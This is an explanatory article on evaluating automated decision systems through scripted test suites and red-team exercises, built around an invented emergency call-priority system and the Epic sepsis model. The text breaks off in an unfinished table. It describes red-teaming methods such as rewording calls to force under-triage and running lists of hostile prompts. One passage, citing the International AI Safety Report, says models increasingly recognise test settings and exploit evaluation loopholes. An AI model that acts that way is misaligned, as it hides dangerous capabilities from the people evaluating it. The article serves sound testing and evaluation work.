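# Red teaming and scripted test suites for evaluating automated decision systems

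## What are scripted test suites and red-team exercises?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or resources, or recommends them to a person who then decides. An organisation that plans to rely on such a system needs to know how often and in what ways it fails. Scripted test suites and red-team exercises are two common ways to find out. A scripted test suite is a set of cases, fixed before the test, with an expected outcome for each. Testers score the system against those outcomes. A red-team exercise is a bounded search, by people or programs, for inputs or conditions that make the system fail. The searchers adjust what they try based on how the system responds.

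### The systems under test

The technology inside an automated decision system can be very simple. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from deterministic rules to generative AI, including software that only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. A rule-based system might sort applications by criteria that officials wrote from experience. A statistical system might estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent. A language model might summarize an applicant's file for the officer who decides eligibility. The directive excludes software that merely applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because applying the rule requires no human judgment. That exclusion matters less to a tester, since a programming error in an age check can still turn away the wrong people.

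An invented call-priority system can serve as an example. Somebody rings an emergency number and describes what is wrong, a call-taker types the description, and the software returns one of four priorities. Priority 1 means there is an immediate threat to life, priority 2 means the emergency can wait some minutes, priority 3 means a clinician should deal with the problem the same day, and priority 4 means the caller should get advice by telephone. The call-taker sees the result and can override it. The software might be a list of trigger phrases, a statistical model fitted to past calls, or a language model with written instructions.

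To test the software with a script, the call centre could write 200 descriptions, ask a panel of emergency physicians to agree on a priority for each, run them all through the software and count how many results match the panel's. If the panel gives priority 1 to a sweating man with crushing chest pain, for example, any other result fails that case. The descriptions stay the same whatever the software returns, so the centre can run them again next month, after an update, and compare the two scores.

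A red team, by contrast, might be two paramedics and a programmer with three days to find callers in serious danger whom the software puts at priority 4. They enter the chest-pain description and get a 1. They rewrite it in the words of a man who plays down his symptoms, mentioning "a bit of indigestion" and an arm that has gone heavy, and get a 3. The change suggests that the understated tone affects the rating, so they keep the tone, remove the mention of his arm, add a remark about last night's curry, and get a 4. They then have to decide whether the 4 is under-triage, the clinical term for assigning a lower urgency than the case needs. Without the heavy arm in the description, some physicians might consider the rating reasonable.

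### Three differences between the methods

The two procedures differ in three respects. They are worth keeping apart, because plenty of real tests combine them in other ways.

A scripted test suite fixes its inputs in advance, while a red-team exercise adapts them to the system's responses. Software testers had a name for adaptive testing, "exploratory testing", well before it was applied to AI systems. The imbus glossary page *exploratory testing* quotes the international standard, in which testers design tests as they go, drawing on their knowledge and "the results of previous tests". Either kind of testing can be manual or automated. A clerk can type in 200 fixed cases by hand, and an automated red-teaming program can generate an input, process the output and use it to generate the next input.

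The correct outcome of a test may be known beforehand or judged afterwards. A test oracle determines whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formally defines it as a partial function from a sequence of test activities (something done to the system, then something observed) to true or false. "Partial" means that an oracle may have no verdict for some inputs. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle is the formula output = input², which covers every input. The physicians' panel has given verdicts on only 200 descriptions, so when the red team types a new one, somebody must judge it.

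Barr and colleagues also distinguish sound oracles, which accept only correct behaviour, from complete oracles, which accept all correct behaviour. In general, no oracle is both. A panel that accepts only priority 2 when priority 1 is just as defensible is incomplete, and it will fail the software for correct answers. Some checks don't require knowing the correct answer. For example, two descriptions that differ only in the caller's name should get the same priority, whatever it is. Testers call the use of such known relationships metamorphic testing, and it gives a red team a partial oracle for inputs that nobody has judged.

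**Cases chosen to represent use or to cause failure.** A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs it receives in real use and how often each occurs. If calls of type *i* make up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of all calls, and the software errs in a fraction *f<sub>i</sub>* of them, the error rate in use is the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>* × *f<sub>i</sub>* over all types. Suppose falls are 60% of calls, chest pain 10% and everything else 30%, with error rates of 1%, 5% and 2%. The overall rate is 0.6% + 0.5% + 0.6% = 1.7%. A suite with cases in those proportions estimates this rate directly, while a suite with equal numbers of each type would give about 2.7%. A red team that spends its three days on chest pain might make the software fail in 30 of 40 attempts, but the error rate in use would still be 1.7%.

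A scripted suite need not follow the operational profile. For example, a tester might script ten cases around the exact age at which a rule changes, to look for errors as a red team does.

### Where the mixed cases belong

The table places six kinds of test by these differences.

| Test | Inputs | Correct outcome | Cases chosen to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted suite of typical calls | Fixed | Known beforehand | Represent use |
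| Fixed list of hostile prompts | Fixed | Usually known beforehand | Cause failure |
| Red team rewording cases with known answers | Adapted | Known beforehand | Cause failure |
| Open red-team exercise | Adapted | Judged afterwards | Cause failure |
| Exploratory testing | Adapted | Judged afterwards | Find new defects while using the system as a user would |
| Field testing | Left to the users | Judged afterwards | Reflect realistic use |

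Fixed lists of hostile prompts cause the most confusion because their makers often sell or publish them as red teaming. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests against a system directly. Most of the evaluation tools sent pre-determined prompts through a pre-determined pipeline. Garak, a typical example from the chip maker NVIDIA, can run a large number of ready-made attacks at once, but a static list of this kind may miss what happens over several turns of conversation. Other tools, such as PyRIT, use a second AI system to attack the one under test. CSET found the 23 resources through contacts in the red-teaming community, so the proportions describe only that collection.

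Classified by procedure, a fixed list of hostile prompts is a scripted test suite. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of governments and their AI institutes, classifies by purpose instead. It separates "red-team testing" from ordinary automated evaluation and gives refusal testing as an example of red-team testing that can run automatically. Procedure is the better guide for interpreting a result, because anyone can rerun a fixed list, including on the next version of the system, whereas the outcome of a search depends on who searched and for how long.

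The paramedics could also reword the panel's 200 descriptions, keeping the clinical facts the same, until the software assigns a different priority. This is still a red-team exercise, since each rewording depends on the last response. But the expected priority carries over from the original case, which mostly settles whether the software was wrong. Red-team findings can also become scripted tests. Once the call centre adds the successful rewording to its suite with an expected priority of 1, it has a regression test, a case that testers rerun after every change to check that something that worked still works.

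Exploratory testing follows a similar procedure to red teaming but is less targeted. According to *Exploratory testing*, a UK government guidance page, the tester explores a system as a user would and is "not looking into anything specific". A red team looks for a particular kind of failure, guided by a threat model that sets out who or what might make the system fail, by what means, and which failures matter.

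### Origins

Scripted testing is an ordinary part of software engineering. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a reference guide to the profession, describes testing as checking that a program behaves as expected on a finite set of cases, selected from a domain that is usually infinite. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a 1981 passage reproduced on the testing site DevelopSense, he wrote that an oracle could consist of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of what the program should do. The current international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), presents both scripted and exploratory testing as options for test designers.

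Red teams came from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified computer systems, and in the 1990s "tiger teams" of hired specialists did similar work for other organisations. In these settings the red team stood in for an opponent with its own intentions. The analogy is looser for the call-priority system, which may have no opponent, only frightened people who describe things badly.

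Both methods then moved into AI evaluation. Scripted suites took the form of benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For multiple-choice questions, the expected answer is a letter. Open-ended responses are often marked against a rubric, a list of criteria that the response must meet, and a second language model may do the marking. The criteria are set beforehand, but the marker must still judge whether the response meets them, and a marker's error can look like an error by the system. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology called benchmarks a common instrument but added that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Red teaming became widely known in AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what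 Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

### Official definitions

NIST (2025) set the two methods side by side, with field testing as a third, in the report on a pilot evaluation of AI applications. Its definitions apply to that pilot, but they are among the clearest available:

- Model testing "evaluates capabilities of an AI application with a pre-defined set of prompts".
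- In red teaming, human testers find out whether an application will "adhere to guardrails in response to adversarial prompting or stress testing". A guardrail here is a requirement that states what information an application may give and what it must withhold.
- Field testing "evaluates what happens when human testers interact with applications in realistic settings".

For example, one of the pilot's tasks was a meal planner. For model testing, NIST used fixed prompts, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs that took account of a nut allergy. Red teamers had instructions to get the application to produce recipes with allergens or other prohibited ingredients, or to withhold food information it should have given. Field testers planned a meal around their own diet or preferences and stopped when they felt they had what they needed.

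This scheme contains mixed cases. The model-testing dialogues used fixed prompts, but annotators judged the responses afterward, as they did for the other dialogues, so the verdicts were not set in advance. One of the fixed prompts asked for the same hamburgers "the more raw, the better", which looks more like an attempt to provoke a bad answer than like a typical request.

*AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes red teaming as "a subset of AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation", which it treats in turn as part of ordinary software testing. Spring and Bawa argue that AI systems are software, and that the supposed novelties of AI (safety risks, unreliable outputs, behaviour that varies from run to run) are old problems. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that led to several deaths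 in the 1980s because of a race condition, a software error in the order of operations that comes and goes and is hard to reproduce. The example shows that unpredictable failure is older than machine learning, but it is weaker evidence that older methods of testing are enough for a system that accepts any sentence a caller might say. Spring and Bawa themselves concede that AI requires some adaptation.

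### The dispute over "AI red teaming"

Spring and Bawa also define AI red teaming as third-party evaluation, and the official definitions differ on this point. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which Feffer and colleagues quote, called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often carried out together with the developer. A company that runs a program to look for failures in its own model is red teaming under the executive order's wording, but not under NIST's definition, which requires human testers, or CISA's, which requires a third party.

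Feffer and colleagues examined six well-known red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. Of the papers, 20 covered manual probing by people, 42 covered probing with the help of AI, 14 covered algorithms that modify a prompt until the model fails, and 28 covered attacks on a particular component of a model. Some of what companies called red teaming was open-ended exploration of what a model could do. Participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, but some practitioners disagree, arguing that safety testing need not imitate an adversary. CSET also notes that the term mostly refers to generative models, and that some forms of red teaming do not carry over to other kinds. For example, testers cannot use hostile phrasing against a system whose only inputs are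 ticked boxes.

Writers on red teaming also disagree about what the red team should examine. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as critical thinking about a whole undertaking, and that AI companies have narrowed it to a search for flaws in a finished model. They would start before anything is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) accepts that prompting a model has value but argues that red teamers must also think about the organisation that builds the model and the society in which it operates. For the call-priority system, that would mean asking whether call-takers at the end of a night shift ever override a priority, which testers can't learn by rewording descriptions of chest pain.

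The wider view is right about where failures come from, but it lets "we red-teamed it" mean almost anything, from a design workshop to an automated attack. Feffer and colleagues warn that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". They propose a list of questions to settle for each exercise, such as which version of the system the team examined, under what threat model, with what access and how much time. A call centre whose supplier reports a successful red-team exercise could start with those questions, and might learn that the team mainly tested whether the software could be made to swear.

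## How does a scripted test suite work, and who decides the correct answers?

To build a scripted test suite, testers write down what the system must do, choose cases, decide the expected outcome for each one, run the system, score the results and compare the score with a threshold. Most of these steps are routine, but deciding the expected outcomes is hard because somebody has to know the right answers or at least be able to defend them. Mistakes in the expected outcomes can make a poor system look good for years.

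### Building the suite

The call centre needs a requirement specific enough that the software could fail it, such as "Gives priority 1 to at least 95% of callers whose lives are in immediate danger." "Prioritizes calls well" is too vague. The specific version also makes clear which cases the testers need.

The simplest way to get cases is to draw past calls at random, which keeps them in the proportions of the operational profile. But a random sample includes few rare calls. If 2% of callers are in immediate danger, 200 random calls will include about four of them, far too few to check a 95% requirement. Testers can get more of the rare calls by sorting past calls by complaint and seriousness and taking a fixed number from each group. If they want the overall error rate, they then weight each group's error rate by its share of real calls.

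Testers also write cases at the boundaries of rules, where small programming errors show up. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on language models that judge test results, uses the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. A programmer who forgot about the 100 and 400 rules would still get every year from 1901 to 2099 right, so the testers need to include a year such as 1900 to catch the mistake. Similarly, if the call centre's guideline treats fever as urgent in babies under three months, the testers would write one call about a feverish baby a day short of three months and another about one a day past it.

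The testers fix the expected outcomes before anyone runs the software, because a physician who knows that the software answered 2 may find good reasons for a 2. They also set the passing threshold in advance, because a team that has just seen a score of 93% will be tempted to decide that 93% is enough. Even a passing score proves little if there are few cases. If the software is a language model, it can give the same description a 1 on one run and a 2 on the next, so the testers have to run each case several times and decide beforehand how to count a case that passes four times out of five.

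The testers rerun the suite after every change to the software. Barr and colleagues point out that regression testing assumes the previous version's behaviour was correct, and that this assumption holds only for some changes. If the supplier fixes a bug, the old expected outcomes still apply. If the supplier adds a feature, the testers need new cases alongside the old ones. If a requirement changes, for example because the centre raises suspected strokes from priority 2 to priority 1, some of the old expected outcomes become wrong, and the suite will fail correct software until someone updates them.

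### Scoring and the weight of an error

Suppose the centre runs the software on 10,000 past calls, 200 of which were emergencies that needed priority 1. The software makes 300 errors. It gives 60 of the emergencies a lower priority and gives priority 1 to 240 calls that didn't need it.

| | True emergency | Other call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software gives priority 1 | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| Software gives a lower priority | 60 | 9,560 | 9,620 |
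| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The software gets 9,700 of the 10,000 calls right, so its accuracy is 97%. Yet it under-triages 60 of the 200 emergencies, or 30%. Because emergencies are so rare, those 60 errors lower accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Software that never gave anyone priority 1 would miss all 200 emergencies and still be 98% accurate.

Testers therefore report the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the software catches, here 140 / 200 = 70%. Specificity is the share of other calls that it correctly leaves at a lower priority, here 9,560 / 9,800 = 97.6%. A call-taker who sees a priority 1 on the screen will also want to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of priority-1 ratings that are right, here 140 / 380 = 37%.

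The two errors also do different harm. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of language models in emergency-department triage, notes that over-triage misallocates scarce resources while under-triage endangers patients who can't wait. To compare two versions of the software, the centre has to decide how many false alarms, *w*, are as bad as one missed emergency. The version in the table has a weighted error of 60*w* + 240. A revised version that missed only 20 emergencies but raised 800 false alarms would have a weighted error of 20*w* + 800. The weighted errors are equal when *w* = 14. A centre that considers a missed emergency worse than 14 needless priority-1 responses should choose the revised version, although its accuracy is only 91.8%.

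Someone has to choose *w*, because the data don't determine it. The choice depends partly on how many ambulances there are, since a false alarm can delay help for someone else in danger. A centre that reports only accuracy has still chosen a weight, because accuracy treats both errors as equal (*w* = 1). With four priorities, the centre would need a weight for each kind of mistake, and rating a heart attack as priority 4 should have a much larger weight than rating it as priority 2.

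### The oracle problem

All these figures assume that somebody knows which 200 calls were emergencies. Running the leap-year function on 1900 is easy, but the test oracle needs a source for the leap-year rule to judge that "false" is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* distinguishes seven sources that an oracle can use as its authority.

For some programs, no such source exists. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called these programs "non-testable" in 1982. In a passage that Barr and colleagues quote, she defines them as programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". She and a colleague, Davis, proposed a partial solution called a pseudo-oracle, which is a second version of the program that a different team writes independently. If the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree on a wrong answer, as two call-priority systems that learned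 from the same past calls easily could.

Barr and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour the test oracle problem. They define "ground truth" as a conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Any usable oracle is an approximation. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore treats oracles as useful but fallible aids. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the assumption of a single ground truth unreasonable, since one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. For example, a dispatcher with two free ambulances and the daughter of a man with chest pain could reasonably want different priorities.

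Small errors in the oracle can badly distort a score when the important cases are rare. Suppose the reviewers of the 10,000 calls wrongly mark 1% of the 9,800 ordinary calls as emergencies. That adds 98 false emergencies to the 200 real ones. Perfect software would give all 98 a lower priority, so its measured sensitivity would be 200 / 298, or 67%.

### Guidelines and expert panels

For the call centre, a written guideline is the easiest oracle to use, and anyone can check its verdicts. It works well where it is explicit. But if it gives priority 1 to "chest pain with sweating", the testers must decide whether a caller who says "clammy" is sweating. Barr and colleagues list this kind of gap between an abstract specification and a concrete output among the main difficulties with written specifications, along with imprecision and the absence of a specification. They also note that specifications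 go out of date quickly. A guideline can also be wrong. If it has no entry for a heart attack felt mainly in the jaw, software that follows it faithfully will pass the test while mishandling that patient's call.

A panel of physicians can decide the expected outcomes for cases like the clammy caller and the aching jaw. The physicians may disagree, though, and if the suite records only the majority vote, a three-to-two decision looks as firm as a unanimous one. Recording the split is better, because testers can then score the disputed cases separately.

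How well a panel judges depends a lot on its procedure. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people evaluated language models on medical tasks, and found gaps in the reliability and generalizability of current practice. In one study they describe, researchers gave ChatGPT forty cases from an ear, nose and throat department, and expert raters judged its diagnoses plausible in 90% of them. An expert can find a diagnosis plausible without having reached it independently, and may be more likely to do so after reading a fluent answer first. Tam and colleagues are wary of replacing the experts with a second language model, and expect human evaluation to remain the gold standard in healthcare for the near future.

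Even a careful panel sees only what the call-taker typed, so it can judge what priority the description deserved but not whether the caller was having a heart attack.

### Outcomes recorded later, and the Epic sepsis model

Testers can look for the correct answers in hospital records, matching each call to the patient's eventual diagnosis and counting it as an emergency if it turned out to be one. But callers who got telephone advice and never went to hospital have no diagnosis to match. If a fast ambulance prevented a cardiac arrest, the record may make it look as if the patient was never in much danger. What a hospital records also depends on what its staff suspected and treated, which helped make a widely used prediction tool look much better than it was.

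Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical-record software, released a model that regularly scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Epic had built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

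In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an external validation, meaning a test by people other than the developer on patients the developer had not used. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They used a definition of sepsis closer to that of US health authorities and dropped the scores of patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had intervened. The AUROC fell to 0.63.

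Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these, for a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 12% involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly, so the alert added little for most of the others. The model's overall accuracy was about 80%, while a model that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate.

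In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. The two sides had used different oracles, and Singh didn't accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. But raising the threshold could only lower the sensitivity further, and it wouldn't change the AUROC, which covers every threshold.

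University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study of how timing affected the model's accuracy in 77,000 hospitalized adults. When the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model picked up signs in the record that a clinician was already worried. A test with an outcome oracle can therefore count predictions as correct when they came too late to help, even if the oracle has the right diagnosis for every patient.

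Results at other hospitals were similar overall but varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in individual validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

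Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, using scores that the model had produced in live operation. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The new version's AUROC barely dropped when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which is where the first version had failed. Most flags were still false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they counted each prediction separately, sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of alerts. These results come from the same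 model and the same patients, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers counted as one case.

The oracle problem also affects the newer study. Its definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis counts as healthy. The model's alerts may also have prompted some of these tests and treatments, which would make the alerts look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because sepsis rates stayed level after the hospitals introduced the new version. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version and more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

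### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test works without a known answer. At the call centre, for example, a tester can change only the caller's name and check that the priority stays the same. Listing the same symptoms in a different order should also leave the priority unchanged. Barr and colleagues give a mathematical example. If a program computes *e<sup>x</sup>*, its output for 0.3 multiplied by its output for −0.3 must equal 1, because *e<sup>a</sup>* × *e<sup>−a</sup>* = 1 for any *a*. The tester can check this without knowing the value of *e*<sup>0.3</sup>.

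A system can pass such a test by giving the same wrong answer each time, such as assigning a heart attack priority 4 under both names. Testers may also be mistaken about which details are irrelevant. A patient's age and sex, for instance, often bear on the diagnosis, so a changed answer may be correct.

The comparison can also go wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 apparent failures, of which 62% on average were real faults. Some of the false alarms came from a task in which the model had to name the relationship between two things in a text. "David Bowie" and "Space Oddity" can be related as "singer" or as "author", and the automatic comparison could count a switch between these valid answers as a fault. Tests with labelled answers found more faults overall, but the metamorphic tests found some that the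 labelled ones missed. The paper counts the human effort of metamorphic testing as zero, which seems too low when people have to weed out more than a third of the alarms. Outputs are easier to compare when the software returns one of four priorities.

A suite's results also depend on which outputs the testers compare. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested three models that can read dental X-rays, adding demographic details to the prompt and recording which recommendations changed across 7,050 comparisons per model. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the urgency rating changed in 0.1% of comparisons but the diagnosis changed in 14.1%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the figures were 0.2% and 7.4%, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both were 3.2%. A suite that compared only urgency would have found almost no change in the first two models.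 To interpret such percentages, testers also need to know how often the answer changes when they submit the same prompt twice, since language models' answers vary from run to run.

### When the answers are right and the score still misleads

Even with a sound oracle, a suite can give misleading results if its mix of cases differs from real use. Suppose the call centre tests its software on 100 emergencies and 100 other calls. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table above, the software would catch 70 emergencies and raise two or three false alarms, so about 97% of its priority-1 ratings would be right. In real use the figure was 37%, because ordinary calls outnumber emergencies by 49 to 1 and produce most of the alarms.

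Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the patient population. The first Epic model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. With the second version, the score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. Wong and colleagues also had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model has no reliable score for them. The published sensitivity therefore doesn't cover these patients, who made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

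Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include a published test suite and its answers. A model can then reproduce answers that it couldn't have worked out. If 50 of the call centre's 200 cases had leaked and the model got all of them right, along with 80% of the rest, it would score 85% when its real level is 80%. The bias grows with the share of leaked cases and can't be detected from the score alone. Testers can look for leaks by rewording the cases while keeping the clinical facts, because a model that relies on memory should do worse on the new wording. Writing new cases and keeping them private is a more dependable safeguard. However, even private cases become less useful if the supplier sees the results after each run and adjusts the software until those particular cases pass.

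A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real-world deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The finding concerns general-purpose models. A call-priority system that only looks for trigger phrases cannot do this, but one built on a general-purpose model might recognize a scripted suite by its tidy paragraphs, complete sentences and repeated textbook emergencies. The call centre can make its cases harder to spot by entering them through the same screen as live calls, with the abbreviations and typing errors that call-takers produce. It can also have physicians review a sample of live calls, then compare the software's error rates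 on the scripted and live cases. If the software does much better on the scripted cases, they differ from real calls in some way that matters, whether or not the model has recognized them.

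## How does a red-team exercise work, and when does its result count as evidence?

A red-team exercise cannot be repeated exactly, unlike a scripted test suite, so readers need to know how the team searched before they can judge the result. The organisers decide what to look for, choose the testers and give them access to the system. The testers probe it, somebody judges which outputs are failures and how serious they are, and the developer repairs the faults and has the system tested again.

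### From scope to retest

The call centre's threat model might say that people in immediate danger sometimes describe their condition vaguely or have a child speak for them. The relevant failure is assigning such a caller priority 3 or 4, and breaking into the centre's network is out of scope. Feffer and colleagues also recommend that organisers state beforehand how much risk they will accept. Otherwise, a manager may decide after seeing the findings that they are tolerable.

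The paramedics know how heart-attack patients talk, and the programmer knows how software handles a very long description. If they can only type into the call-taker's screen, they use the system as its users do. If they can also read the software's instructions or its list of trigger phrases, they will probably find faults faster, though some of those faults may never arise in a real call. Some AI companies have given expert testers a version of the model without its safety guardrails. A failure in that version doesn't show that the finished product would fail the same way.

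While probing, the testers record every input and output, along with the software's version and settings, so that others can reproduce a failure. If the software is a language model, they also submit each promising input several times. CSET (2024) reports that the red-teaming event at that year's DEF CON required participants to prove that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output. A description that gets a priority 4 in 19 runs out of 20 and one that gets it in 1 run out of 20 are both worth reporting, but the supplier should know how often each one gets that result.

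Somebody other than the tester should judge the output, because a person who has spent three hours looking for a failure wants to have found one. The DEF CON organisers defined a flaw as a significant departure from the model card, which describes how the model and its guardrails should behave, and a team of judges reviewed every report by hand over the weekend. Judging is harder when people disagree about the risk itself. Feffer and colleagues call a risk "consentive" if people agree on what it is and how dangerous it is, such as a leak of private data, and "dissentive" if they don't, as with hate speech. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks. At the call centre, everyone would agree that priority 4 is wrong for an unconscious man, but physicians might disagree about the caller who mentions indigestion.

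The judges grade a failure's severity by how much harm it would do and how easily it would come up in practice. A misspelling of "unconscious" that leads the system to assign priority 4 deserves a higher grade than a strange 300-word description that does the same, since call-takers misspell words every day.

Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track the findings, rank them by risk, fix the ones that matter and check that the fixes cause no new problems. Suppose the supplier responds to the indigestion case by adding "indigestion" to the phrases that trigger priority 1. The original description now passes, but the fix may cover only that word, so the team should also try "heartburn" and "a funny tummy". The team should also rerun the scripted suite, because the system may now send an ambulance to everyone with ordinary indigestion.

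### The PIEE cycle

*The PIEE Cycle* (Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) adapts these steps to language models that help with clinical decisions. The researchers, mostly at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, wanted a procedure that clinicians could follow without training in AI. PIEE stands for planning and preparation, information gathering and prompt generation, execution, and evaluation. In the planning phase, the red team sets its goals and lists the system's known defences and weaknesses. A children's emergency department might decide to test how reliably a model triages babies with fever. The red team then studies the model, writes prompts around patient cases, submits them under a consistent protocol and scores the responses. It repeats the cycle as models and clinical guidelines change.

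In the paper's worked example, a 40-year-old woman is due to have rhinoplasty, an elective nose operation. Her haemoglobin A1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, is 9, and she has not been taking her diabetes medicines reliably. Guidelines call for postponing the operation. The tester wrote as the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, and cleared her for surgery anyway. The model's reply was that the decision was the attending's, but that "ideally" her blood sugar should be better controlled first. The team found the reply factually sound but incomplete. They marked it down on safety because it did not firmly oppose the plan, and concluded that the model had a bias towards authority.

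That conclusion goes further than the example supports. The paper doesn't report running the same case without the clearance, or with clearance from a medical student, so the model may respond just as mildly in those cases. That comparison would be a metamorphic test and would take a few minutes. The scoring is also unclear. The proposed scale runs from 1 to 5, with 5 the most dangerous, yet in the example a response that the team considered unsafe receives "low ratings". Two graders could easily score the same response in opposite directions.

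Trabilsy and colleagues describe PIEE as a conceptual framework that nobody has yet validated. In June 2025 they had a study under way in three clinical areas at the Mayo Clinic and expected preliminary findings by the end of that year. The study would count the vulnerabilities that teams found, measure how closely raters agreed on the scores, and track whether the models' behaviour changed after repeated rounds.

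### Attacks on outputs and examination of the whole system

In the rhinoplasty example, the team tests the model's reply to a prompt, which Majumdar and colleagues call micro-level red teaming. Their macro-level red teaming examines the whole system and its purpose through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At every stage, the team asks whether the system works in people's interests and whether it could work against them.

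At the start of the call-priority project, once the centre has shown that it needs the software, a macro-level team would ask what the software must never do. When the designers draw the screen, the team would ask how it shows uncertainty and whether call-takers will rely on it too much. The team would look in the training data, which is made up of past calls, for groups who seldom ring, and ask what call-takers will do if an update fails on a busy Saturday night. Once the software is running, the team would ask whether anyone would notice a slow decline in quality. It would also plan for the software's retirement, since staff may by then have forgotten how to manage without it.

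An attack on outputs leaves a logged failure that other people can reproduce, whereas a macro-level team often produces a prediction, such as that tired call-takers will stop overriding the software. Somebody must then count the overrides on night shifts to test it. Findings at one level can still help interpret those at the other, and Majumdar and colleagues recommend sharing them. For example, if call-takers turn out never to override a priority 4, every under-triaged emergency that the paramedics found becomes more serious, because nobody is likely to catch the error. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their proposal depends on habits from cybersecurity that may not carry over to AI.

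### Experts, members of the public and programs

The choice of testers affects the cost of an exercise, the range of failures it covers and the chance that a second exercise would find the same ones.

| | Domain experts | Members of the public | Automated red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
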